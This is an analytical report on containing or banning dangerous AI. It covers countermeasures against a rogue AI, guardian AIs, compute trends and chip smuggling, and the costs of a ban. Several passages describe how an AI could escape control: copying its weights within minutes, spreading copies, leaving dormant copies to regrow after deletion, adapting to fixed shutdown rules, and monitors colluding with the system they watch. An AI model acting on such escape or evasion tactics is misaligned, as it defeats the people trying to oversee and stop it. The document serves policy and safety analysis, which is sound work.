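A system that could copy itself would leave very little time to stop it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that the weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte. Copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes. Training such a model may require 10,000 chips or more, but a few are enough to run it, so copies could run in many places.

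### A rogue AI that has spread

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures with worldwide reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the AI is an imminent threat to humanity and the US government, and that leaders would therefore accept severe damage to stop it.

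The most destructive measure would be to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics and power grids on the ground. But buildings would protect many computers, and nobody can find out how many without trying it. Vermeer estimates that it might take about 150 explosions to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and fire back. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. Turchin and colleagues warn that industry and food distribution could stop, causing mass starvation unless societies had prepared.

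Shutting down the internet would make it harder for a dangerous AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. It would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control systems of power and water companies. The internet has no central switch, and its traffic can take many routes through cables, satellites and private networks in different countries. A capable AI might find routes that the shutdown missed. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove every copy without using the internet to organise the work.

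The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power it needed. Others would hunt for its copies and delete them. These programs would do less damage than the other measures, but they don't exist yet. A hunter might need so much freedom to win that people could lose control of it, creating a second rogue AI. Hunters would have more computing power if their makers gave them whole data centres, since the original rogue AI might have to steal its own from scattered machines.

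Vermeer thinks the AI programs are the most promising of the three measures, but he doesn't consider any of them reliable. He concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing such an emergency and agree in advance how they would respond together. With enough preparation, many countries could take smaller local measures at the same time, so no single country would have to attempt something drastic alone.

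### Preparing for an emergency

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends different plans for accidents and for systems that resist shutdown. If thousands of trading agents started competing so fast that they drained the money from a market, an automatic circuit breaker could stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall in prices. The danger would end once the agents could no longer interact. But a system working against its operators could adapt to a fixed rule like this, so officials would need a series of increasingly severe measures, with the authority to use each one settled in advance.

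Responders would also have to remove the system before restoring normal services. If it had 10,000 copies and they deleted 99.9% of them, ten would remain. If those doubled every day, there would be more than 10,000 again after ten days. Gruetzemacher warns that a system might leave dormant copies on many devices so that it could recover in this way.

A country with reserves of food and medicine and backup power could survive a longer shutdown, so its leaders would be more willing to order one. Gruetzemacher thinks such preparations are politically easier than a pause in AI development, and they would be useful in other disasters too. Barnett and colleagues suggest making it harder for a rogue system to gather resources. Cloud companies, financial services and online job sites could check that each customer was a real person.

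Someone must also decide when an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for this. It recommends that developers write down and regularly rehearse how they would escalate their response. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that international organisations prepare procedures they could start without waiting for governments to negotiate.

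Governments have done little of this so far. Matthews reports in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* that the United States first published a general plan for major cyberattacks in 2016, and that officials drafted an update in 2024. The plan would help with coordination, but it doesn't give officials the fast legal route to a shutdown that Colgan and colleagues found missing. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which participants played the president's security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

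*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 participants played cabinet members. China's official AI safety framework has included preventing loss of control among its principles since 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The one-day exercises and China's principle are useful beginnings, but no government appears to have published a tested plan for shutting down an AI that resists.

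Britain has considered the question most openly. Jarvis (2026) said in a parliamentary answer in February that the government's register of AI risks includes loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence*). Asked in Parliament how departments were coordinating their preparations, Narayan (2026) described research and named no plan for a response (*Artificial Intelligence*). Kelly (2026) reported in September that members of the House of Lords had then called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

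The British government rejected the idea within days, and the Cabinet Office said that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Its reason was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Blocking would do little about a model running abroad, but the power could still stop one running in a British data centre. An international shutdown would also need each government to have the power to act at home. On 23 September, Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote that the government was keeping the "full range of potential interventions under consideration".

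### An AI that stops other AIs

A guardian AI could act before a dangerous system existed. It might watch every large data centre at once and respond in seconds, which human inspectors can't do.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny" in a 2012 paper. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, receive information from a worldwide surveillance network and command a large force of robots. It would mainly delay the arrival of much stronger AI until people understood the subject better, though it would also help end disease and poverty. Goertzel would build in strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly making itself more intelligent, or doing things a large majority of people would oppose. It would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

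Turchin and colleagues list several ways one AI could reach this position. A country might use the first superintelligence as a weapon. The AI might instead gain influence peacefully, by making money or by settling disputes so well that governments came to rely on it. Countries could also build a guardian together, in a project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, or create "AI police", a global surveillance system to find dangerous projects.

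Turchin and colleagues also suggest gathering the best researchers in a single project, like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They contrast this care with later programmes, such as the Soviet one, which exploded a bomb over its own troops. The comparison is weak, because the United States also held exercises with soldiers near nuclear explosions in the 1950s.

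In Yudkowsky's idea of a "pivotal act", an AI performs one large task that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the type of chip used to train most AI models. He doesn't recommend this and uses it only as a slight overestimate of how much power the AI would need. A single task is in some ways safer than an AI Nanny, since the AI could stop afterwards and people wouldn't live under its control. But factories could replace the chips, so the act would only delay a dangerous AI unless something also stopped the factories.

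### Why the guardian might be the danger

A guardian AI must be trustworthy and strong enough to defeat any dangerous AI. If developers knew how to build a powerful, trustworthy AI, they would already have solved much of the problem the guardian was supposed to address. A guardian built without that knowledge could itself cause the catastrophe.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe without a guardian is 30%. A guardian that is 80% likely to work as intended, and otherwise destroys humanity, would lower the risk to 20%, while one that is 60% likely to work would raise it to 40%. A guardian's makers might not know which kind they had built, because it could behave well until it gained control of the robots. Even a 0.1% chance of failure each year would add up to about 18% over an AI Nanny's 200 years.

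Even if a guardian AI always obeyed its owners, it would matter who they were, because they could overrule every government and might use it against political opponents as well as dangerous AI projects. Turchin and colleagues worry that using the first AI to take over the world gives countries a reason to turn AI into a weapon. Rival governments would also have a strong reason to sabotage the guardian before it was finished.

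The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that merely planning a pivotal act does harm, because a company that intended to impose its will on the world would lose the trust of governments and other companies and give competitors more reason to race. He thought many people and institutions working together could provide the same protection, for instance by using AI to demonstrate the dangers and then regulating computer hardware. Yudkowsky doubts that governments would respond in time, so he looks for something a single project could do.

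### Smaller guardians

Some people answer these objections by proposing a guardian with less power. It could, for example, analyse the power use and network traffic of registered data centres and alert human inspectors when it found something suspicious. An error would lead to a wasted visit or a missed violation, but not to a robot attack. This guardian could work only if governments had already agreed to register their chips and admit inspectors, so it could support a prohibition but not replace one.

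Goertzel's design also relies on limits, but his AI Nanny would still control robots and surveillance everywhere. Yudkowsky argues that no system weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. If he is right, a limited guardian would be either too weak to do its job or still unsafe.

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano rejected the need for a single decisive act. He argued that AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, by helping with alignment research, providing convincing evidence of the risk and using up opportunities that a rogue AI would need in order to grow. For example, if defenders had repaired the weaknesses in most computer networks, a rogue system would have fewer machines to take over. But this approach takes time, and the AI systems doing the work must be reliable enough not to sabotage it.

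People would also need to place less trust in any one system if several checked one another. If three monitors each had an independent 80% chance of noticing a dangerous project, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But developers often use similar data and methods, so the monitors might share a flaw. If there were a 5% chance that a shared flaw made all three fail, the overall chance of missing the project would rise to about 5.8%. The monitors might also cooperate with the system they were meant to catch.

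Different companies or countries could build the monitors separately, using different methods. This would make shared flaws less likely and prevent any one government from controlling the whole system. It would also create disputes over which monitor to trust, for example if an American monitor raised an alarm about a Chinese project and a Chinese monitor didn't.

### Rescue by aliens

Cappelen and colleagues mention the possibility that God, aliens or the creators of a simulation might save humanity. They call this a "deus ex machina", after the ancient theatre device of lowering a god onto the stage by crane to settle the plot. Any of these powers might be able to stop an AI, but it is uncertain whether they exist or would want to help.

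Aliens would have to know about the danger and be close enough to act in time. If the nearest civilisation were 100 light years away, a distress signal would take 100 years to arrive, and help would take at least another 100 to reach Earth. Rescue would therefore depend on aliens, or machines they had sent, already being nearby.

Nobody has found any sign of aliens, although the galaxy has existed long enough for a civilisation to have spread across it. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, takes account of the great uncertainty about how often life and intelligence arise. It puts the probability that humans are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, depending on how strongly the failure to detect aliens counts as evidence. Aliens might also be hiding. Under the "zoo hypothesis", which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973, they watch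 Earth but deliberately leave it alone. That would explain why nobody has detected them, but it gives little reason to expect them to rescue humans from a dangerous AI.

Some scientists suspect that most civilisations destroy themselves before they can spread. The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in 2024 that AI might be the cause. If so, other civilisations faced the same danger and nobody saved them. However, an AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread through space, and astronomers haven't seen signs of that.

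Past disasters on Earth are weak evidence about whether aliens would act against a rogue AI. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people but did not threaten anyone on another planet, whereas an AI that planned to expand into space might. Aliens might destroy it for their own safety, but that would not require them to save the people on Earth, and they might act only after those people were dead.

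### Rescue by simulators

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three statements is true. Almost all civilisations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, or almost none of those that could do so choose to, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The argument assumes that a computer simulation of a brain can be conscious. Let p be the share of civilisations that gain the ability, i the share of those that use it, and n the average number of simulations each of these runs. The share of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then:

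Simulated share = (p × i × n) ÷ (p × i × n + 1)

If 1% of civilisations gained the ability, 1% of those used it and each civilisation that used it ran a million simulations, p × i × n would be 100, and about 99% of such people would be simulated. If AI destroyed nearly every civilisation first, p could be so small that almost none of them would be simulated. Bostrom's argument doesn't establish which of the three statements is true.

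We also can't infer from it what the simulators want. They might be running the simulation to learn how civilisations deal with AI, and a rescue would spoil the experiment. They could also switch the simulation off, or restart it from a point before the disaster. Nobody inside would remember a disaster the simulators had erased, so the historical record can't show whether they have ever intervened.

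### Rescue by God

God would stop a dangerous AI only if God exists, acts in the world and chooses to prevent this disaster. Many Christians, Jews and Muslims believe that God has intervened in history, while deists believe that God created the universe but doesn't interfere with it.

Past disasters are stronger evidence against expecting God to stop a dangerous AI, because a God who cared about people would presumably have cared about the victims. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 killed tens of thousands of people on All Saints' Day, when many were in church. Believers have offered explanations for why God permits such suffering, but these don't make a rescue from AI more likely. Some say God lets people make free choices even when those choices do great harm, and building a lethal AI would be such a choice. Others say humans can't understand God's reasons, in which case they can't predict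 a rescue either.

A believer might answer that God permits terrible disasters but would never permit human extinction. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence for this, because people could only ever find themselves in a world where extinction hadn't happened yet, whether or not anyone was protecting them. In Genesis, God promises Noah never again to destroy all life with a flood, but that promise is about what God will do and doesn't clearly cover what people might do to themselves.

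### Should the possibility change what people do?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an outside power would save humanity if everything else failed, and nobody can change that chance. The moderate optimist's risk of destruction, 6.25% in the layered model, would fall to about 5.6%. A safety measure that would otherwise cut the risk by one percentage point would cut it by 0.9 points. Every measure would lose a tenth of its value, so the best one would still be the best. Only measures that were barely worthwhile would stop being so.

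Expecting a rescue could do harm if it made people careless. If governments relaxed their precautions and the risk before any rescue rose from 6.25% to 8%, the risk after allowing for a possible rescue would be 7.2%. That is higher than the 6.25% they would have faced if they had kept their precautions and no rescuer existed.

The calculation changes if a rescuer would prevent some disasters but not others. Someone convinced that aliens would stop a rogue AI but ignore a pandemic should put more effort into preventing pandemics. It also changes if people can influence the rescuer. A believer who thinks prayer might help has a reason to pray, and can do so without giving up other precautions.

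In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers another way non-human powers might matter. He uses "cosmic host" for the being or beings whose preferences count most on the largest scale, which could include alien civilisations, simulators, gods or superintelligences that already exist elsewhere. They may expect newcomers to follow certain norms. Bostrom argues that humans may have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms, and to be humble about imposing human values on everyone else.

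People might be able to influence the goals of a new superintelligence, but not the chance of a rescue. However, the host might care at least as much about the AI as about the humans who made it. If the host wanted humanity to create a well-behaved superintelligence, a permanent prohibition could go against its wishes, while a delay to learn how to build one safely might not. Nobody knows whether the host exists or what its norms are, so the idea gives lawmakers little practical guidance.

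## What could put a ban out of reach?

Governments could lose the ability to enforce a ban on frontier AI before they agree on one. If training methods keep improving, small, unregistered clusters of chips may become able to produce a dangerous model. If the weights of such a model became public, nobody could recall every copy. In December 2026 a ban still looked enforceable, because most AI computing power was in a few large data centres and very few companies could make more of it. How long a ban remains enforceable depends largely on how fast training methods improve, and estimates of that speed differ by a factor of 20.

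### What governments could undo later

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI describes 15 developments that could put a ban out of reach and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He favours a halt and co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement. His test is whether governments could still enforce an agreement like it.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
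|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities by running for longer | Training across scattered sites; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
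| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; a war, or a spread of AI development to more countries | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; lack of credible penalties |

Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe, substantially help build another model that could, or do either after someone modified it. A model would therefore count even if all it could do was automate AI research.

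The ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on the reasoning that a government can change its mind about inspections but scientists can't unlearn a training method.

Reversible problems still matter because they can cause irreversible ones. In Barnett's scheme, eight of the other 14 developments can lead directly to someone building a dangerous model. Suppose a major power refuses to let inspectors into its military sites. Other countries can't tell whether it is doing forbidden research, so they resume their own. The research produces better training methods, and a developer uses them to build a dangerous model. Even if the first country admits inspectors five years later, the methods and the model will still exist.

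Some developments make others worse without causing them. Untracked chips, for example, give people more places to use better training methods, though they don't improve the methods themselves.

### How fast does training get cheaper?

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year. The threefold estimate comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023 and mainly covers initial training. The 60-fold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included later refinement. Averaging the same data differently gave 16-fold, and the author expected about 20-fold in the following year.

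Other estimates fall in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no progress to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold and an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

The estimates vary so much partly because developers publish little about their compute use. One method is to pick a level of ability, find successive models that reached it with less compute, and measure how fast the compute required fell. The result sometimes depends on only a handful of models. Developers also tune their models to do well on standard tests, which can make progress look faster than it is.

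A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, can do about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at half speed. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 400 times larger. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the cluster can match that run in a year of work after t years, where:

gᵗ = 400, so t = ln 400 ÷ ln g

| Improvement a year | Years until 16 H100s can match today's 10²⁶ FLOP |
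|---|---|
| Threefold | 5.5 |
| Sixfold | 3.3 |
| Tenfold | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 |

Nobody knows whether a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would be dangerous. If the dangerous level were ten times higher, the cluster could reach it after about two more years of threefold annual progress, or one more year of tenfold progress. The cluster would also become cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, so chips equivalent to 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, might cost about $135,000 five years later.

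Small clusters may gain less from new methods than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Epoch AI calculates that the study's results imply an improvement of about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the size the cluster could manage. At that rate, the cluster would need about seven and a half years. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate is valid only if the pattern continues in runs 100,000 times larger. It also leaves out improvements in training data, which may account for most of the recent progress.

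### What limits on research would change

If limits on research slowed improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the cluster would need almost 15 years to catch up instead of five and a half. At 1.2-fold, it would need 33 years. MIRI's ban might have to last for decades. To keep the cluster from catching up for 30 years, governments would have to hold improvement to about 22% a year, which is a demanding target.

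A limit on chips would not by itself stop algorithmic innovation, according to Barnett (2025). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines 36 innovations used to train two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the computing power needed to develop each one. By these estimates, half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips.

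But halving the number of innovations may not halve progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Researchers with few chips might also fail to recognise an important method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that halves the compute needed in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP but cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. Someone who could do only the small run would have little reason to think the method was special. A limit on chips might therefore slow research more than Barnett's count suggests, but it wouldn't stop research, since the inventors of the transformer trained their original models on just eight chips.

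People could also use better data to get around a limit on algorithms. DistilBERT, a small model released in 2019, was trained to imitate a larger one and kept 97% of its ability with about 3% of the training compute. If a ban let people keep using today's models, they could use them to train new ones in the same way.

### Chips that governments can't find

Smuggling shows how hard it may be to account for every chip. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5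 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

Trade records are further evidence of this. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Even 1% of the smuggled chips, or 6,600, could exceed the draft agreement's training limit within days. But the smuggled chips are hidden mainly from the American government. Selling them isn't illegal in China, so a Chinese government that supported a ban could probably find many of them through its own companies. It would have more trouble proving to the United States that it had found and declared them all.

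Even if the untracked share stayed at 3%, the amount of untracked computing power would keep rising as more AI chips are sold. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers are also getting better at training one model across scattered sites, which would make small hidden clusters more useful.

Production of new AI chips is still concentrated. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough fast memory. Barnett thinks new chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

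### Why a finished model is harder to contain

A model needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so inspectors looking for copies of a dangerous model would have to check even the small clusters that the draft agreement does not cover.

Even the largest models are easy to copy. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in July 2026. At one byte each, the parameters would take about 37 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

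Deleting the model would not be enough, because the developer couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many earlier versions. Even if secure records showed where each copy went, someone might have extracted the weights by measuring the chips' physical signals, and the developer would be in the best position to do this. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

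Nuclear disarmament is easier to check than an AI ban would be. When South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors could compare its stock of enriched uranium with what its plants had produced. Inspectors could not look for hidden copies of an AI model this way, because copying a file uses up no material that they could measure.

If a company built a dangerous model but kept it private, Barnett would at least have governments monitor everything the company ran and watch for theft. But someone might have stolen the model's weights before the monitoring began. If only a small group had them, police might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but probably not after thousands of people had downloaded them.

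### How far behind are public models?

On 3 December 2026, the best model with public weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best model that companies offered to customers. Raschka (2026) calculated this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by finding the date when a closed model first reached the same score on a set of tests. The best American model with public weights, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gaps could be longer.

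Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a gap of about 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete. The gap in hacking ability is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Public models can already do some damage. One of them, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

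These gaps limit how long a government could wait after a leading company built a dangerous model. If officials took four months to confirm the danger and agree on a response, another developer might already have published an equally capable model. Officials could gain time by restricting the publication of weights, but Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it.

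### Is it already too late?

Some analysts think governments can no longer stop AI development. An article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, argues that knowledge "cannot be uninvented" and that governments should instead control the most dangerous uses of AI. It describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026 because of a vulnerability, which Anthropic said could already be reproduced in rival systems. The case is good evidence that stopping one company isn't enough, but weaker evidence against a worldwide ban, which would apply to the rivals too.

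*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest controls on hardware would not stop progress in language models, because some improvements in methods work without more compute. MIRI's draft restricts research for the same reason. If governments can't enforce the research restrictions, a ban based on training compute will work for only some years.

*We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that political obstacles will put a ban out of reach first. As economies come to depend on AI, stopping costs them more, and the essay predicts that it will become politically impossible within a few years. Barnett shares this worry but thinks job losses and misuse of AI could create pressure to stop. The polls and bills of 2026 suggest that concern about AI has been growing along with dependence on it.

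### Would governments see the point of no return?

Barnett argues that governments will get no clear sign when it is about to become too late for a ban. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and before a developer trains a new model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. Current tests also can't establish whether a model could start a dangerous chain of AI research by itself.

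This is more convincing for some developments than others. Weights are published openly and a new chip industry would take years to build, so governments could see both happening. Scher and colleagues note that if methods improved by exactly threefold each year, there would be plenty of warning before an agreement became unstable. A sudden improvement might give almost none. Governments can therefore expect some warning, but probably not enough to wait until the last safe moment to act.

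Suppose the window is equally likely to close at any time in the next ten years, and a ban takes two years to prepare. Governments that start now have an 80% chance of finishing in time. If they wait three years for better evidence, the chance falls to 50%. Waiting could still be reasonable if the preparations were very expensive or the danger was unlikely, so Barnett recommends starting with measures that cost relatively little:

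- **Track existing chips.** Governments would act against smuggling, require location checks in new chips and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- **Keep chip production concentrated.** Export controls would keep manufacturing equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.
- **Develop monitoring.** Governments would pay for better ways to tell training from inference, strong enough to resist another state.
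- **Watch what models can do.** Developers would have to report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips. Inspectors might work permanently at their offices, as they do at American nuclear plants.
- **Talk to rivals.** The United States and China would exchange information about their large data centres and the progress of their models.

Some of these measures have begun, including California's protection for whistleblowers and the US-China channel for reporting incidents. They would also help governments that only want to slow AI development or impose safety rules. But a university that had to rent its computing power would have less control over its research, and chip makers would lose some customers.

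More seriously, these measures mostly address problems that Barnett rates as reversible or only difficult to reverse. Reporting might reveal a dangerous model before its release, but none of the measures would directly slow progress in training methods or forbid companies from publishing weights. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year and governments spent three years on these preparations, 16 H100s could by then match a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

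## What would a ban cost, and what new dangers would it create?

A ban on frontier AI would delay new medicines and economic growth, and governments could abuse the powers they used to enforce it. For people alive today, a ten-year delay might still be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk of extinction to below about 13%. A far smaller reduction would be enough if future generations count. Enforcement would become much more intrusive if home computers could train dangerous models, because governments would have to watch ordinary people as well as data centres.

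### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

He first considers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. With x as the probability that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy if:

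(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

The threshold falls to 33% if the superintelligence adds only 20 years. Life expectancy is also a questionable guide, because maximizing it could mean accepting a 96% risk that everyone dies immediately in exchange for a 4% chance of very long lives. Bostrom himself notes that few people would accept a coin toss between dying now and doubling the time they have left.

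A temporary ban offers another choice, which is to wait until superintelligence is safer. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety research lowers it, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the death rate afterwards (1/1,400). Bostrom's formula is:

Best delay in years = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. For a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is then about eight months. If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting isn't worthwhile.

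| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow research makes waiting pointless, while very fast research soon finishes the job. The longest delays come in between.

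These delays are probably too short because Bostrom assumes too high a death rate. His rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the real figure is about 0.8% because so many people are young. With the real rate, his formula's best delay for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress rises from eight months to almost 11 years. The true answer would be slightly lower, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged.

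### What a ten-year ban would have to achieve

At the real death rate, about 8% of the people alive today would die during a ten-year ban. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths if it went well, and that the risk of extinction without a ban is 20%. The ban saves lives on balance only if it brings the risk below p, where:

(1 − 0.08) × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.2, so p ≈ 13%

If superintelligence could prevent only half of the deaths, a cut to about 17% would be enough.

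Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If future people would otherwise outnumber those alive now by 100 to 1, extinction would mean the loss of about 100 times as many lives. The ban would then need to lower the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. But delay could also endanger future generations. If other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, a 30-year ban would add about three percentage points to the risk of extinction.

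Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* deliberately counts only existing people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected there that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this view on its own, but thinks it worth working out as one part of a fuller ethics. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of life-years leaves out.

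People alive today also have different interests. An 80-year-old American has a 5% or 6% chance of dying within a year, and a 20-year-old about 0.1%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and so should a government that gives priority to the worst off.

### Slower growth and specialised tools

The economic cost depends on how much new models would have added to growth. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grew by 3% a year under a ban and would have grown by 4% without one, it would be about $16 trillion a year smaller after ten years. If AI would have raised growth to 10%, the economy would be about half the size it could have been by then. The economist Charles Jones has modelled this trade-off between growth and extinction risk, and Bostrom notes that the results depend heavily on how quickly extra income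 loses its value as people get richer.

Aguirre thinks people would lose much less than this from a ban. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that biologists and doctors with specialised tools could achieve most of what people want from superintelligence. He accepts that cures would take longer, "a real cost", but says that almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited. That is true of a ten-year delay, which about 92% of people would survive, but not of a 40-year delay, during which perhaps half would die.

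### Pausing later instead of sooner

Bostrom would rather developers moved quickly until they could build a very capable system, then paused for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Safety researchers could learn more from the real system than from weaker ones, and it could help with their work. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also worries that if an early pause seemed pointless, people would be less willing to pause when it mattered.

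Scher and colleagues want to stop development before a dangerous model exists, because containing one is much harder than preventing it. A late pause also depends on the leading developer having time to spare, and Bostrom says that current leads are a few months at most. His late pause is the better approach if researchers can safely contain the finished system, but the escapes of July 2026 are a reason to doubt that they can.

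### Would a ban need a surveillance state?

On a panel in November 2026, Hendrycks called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, said a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*).

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered when such surveillance might be justified. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that almost certainly devastates the civilisation that discovers it, unless that civilisation has unusually strong government. In an example quoted in Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Banning nuclear physics might not help once people knew the recipe, and nobody could eliminate all the glass and metal.

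Bostrom thinks a civilisation in this position would need two abilities it now lacks. Police would have to stop individuals before they acted, which might mean making everyone wear a device that continuously recorded sound and video. There would also have to be a way to make states cooperate even when each had a strong reason not to. He thinks the danger of a black ball is a reason for more surveillance, but that other considerations, including the danger of tyranny, might outweigh it. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is less reassuring about AI, because a developer could cause a catastrophe by accident.

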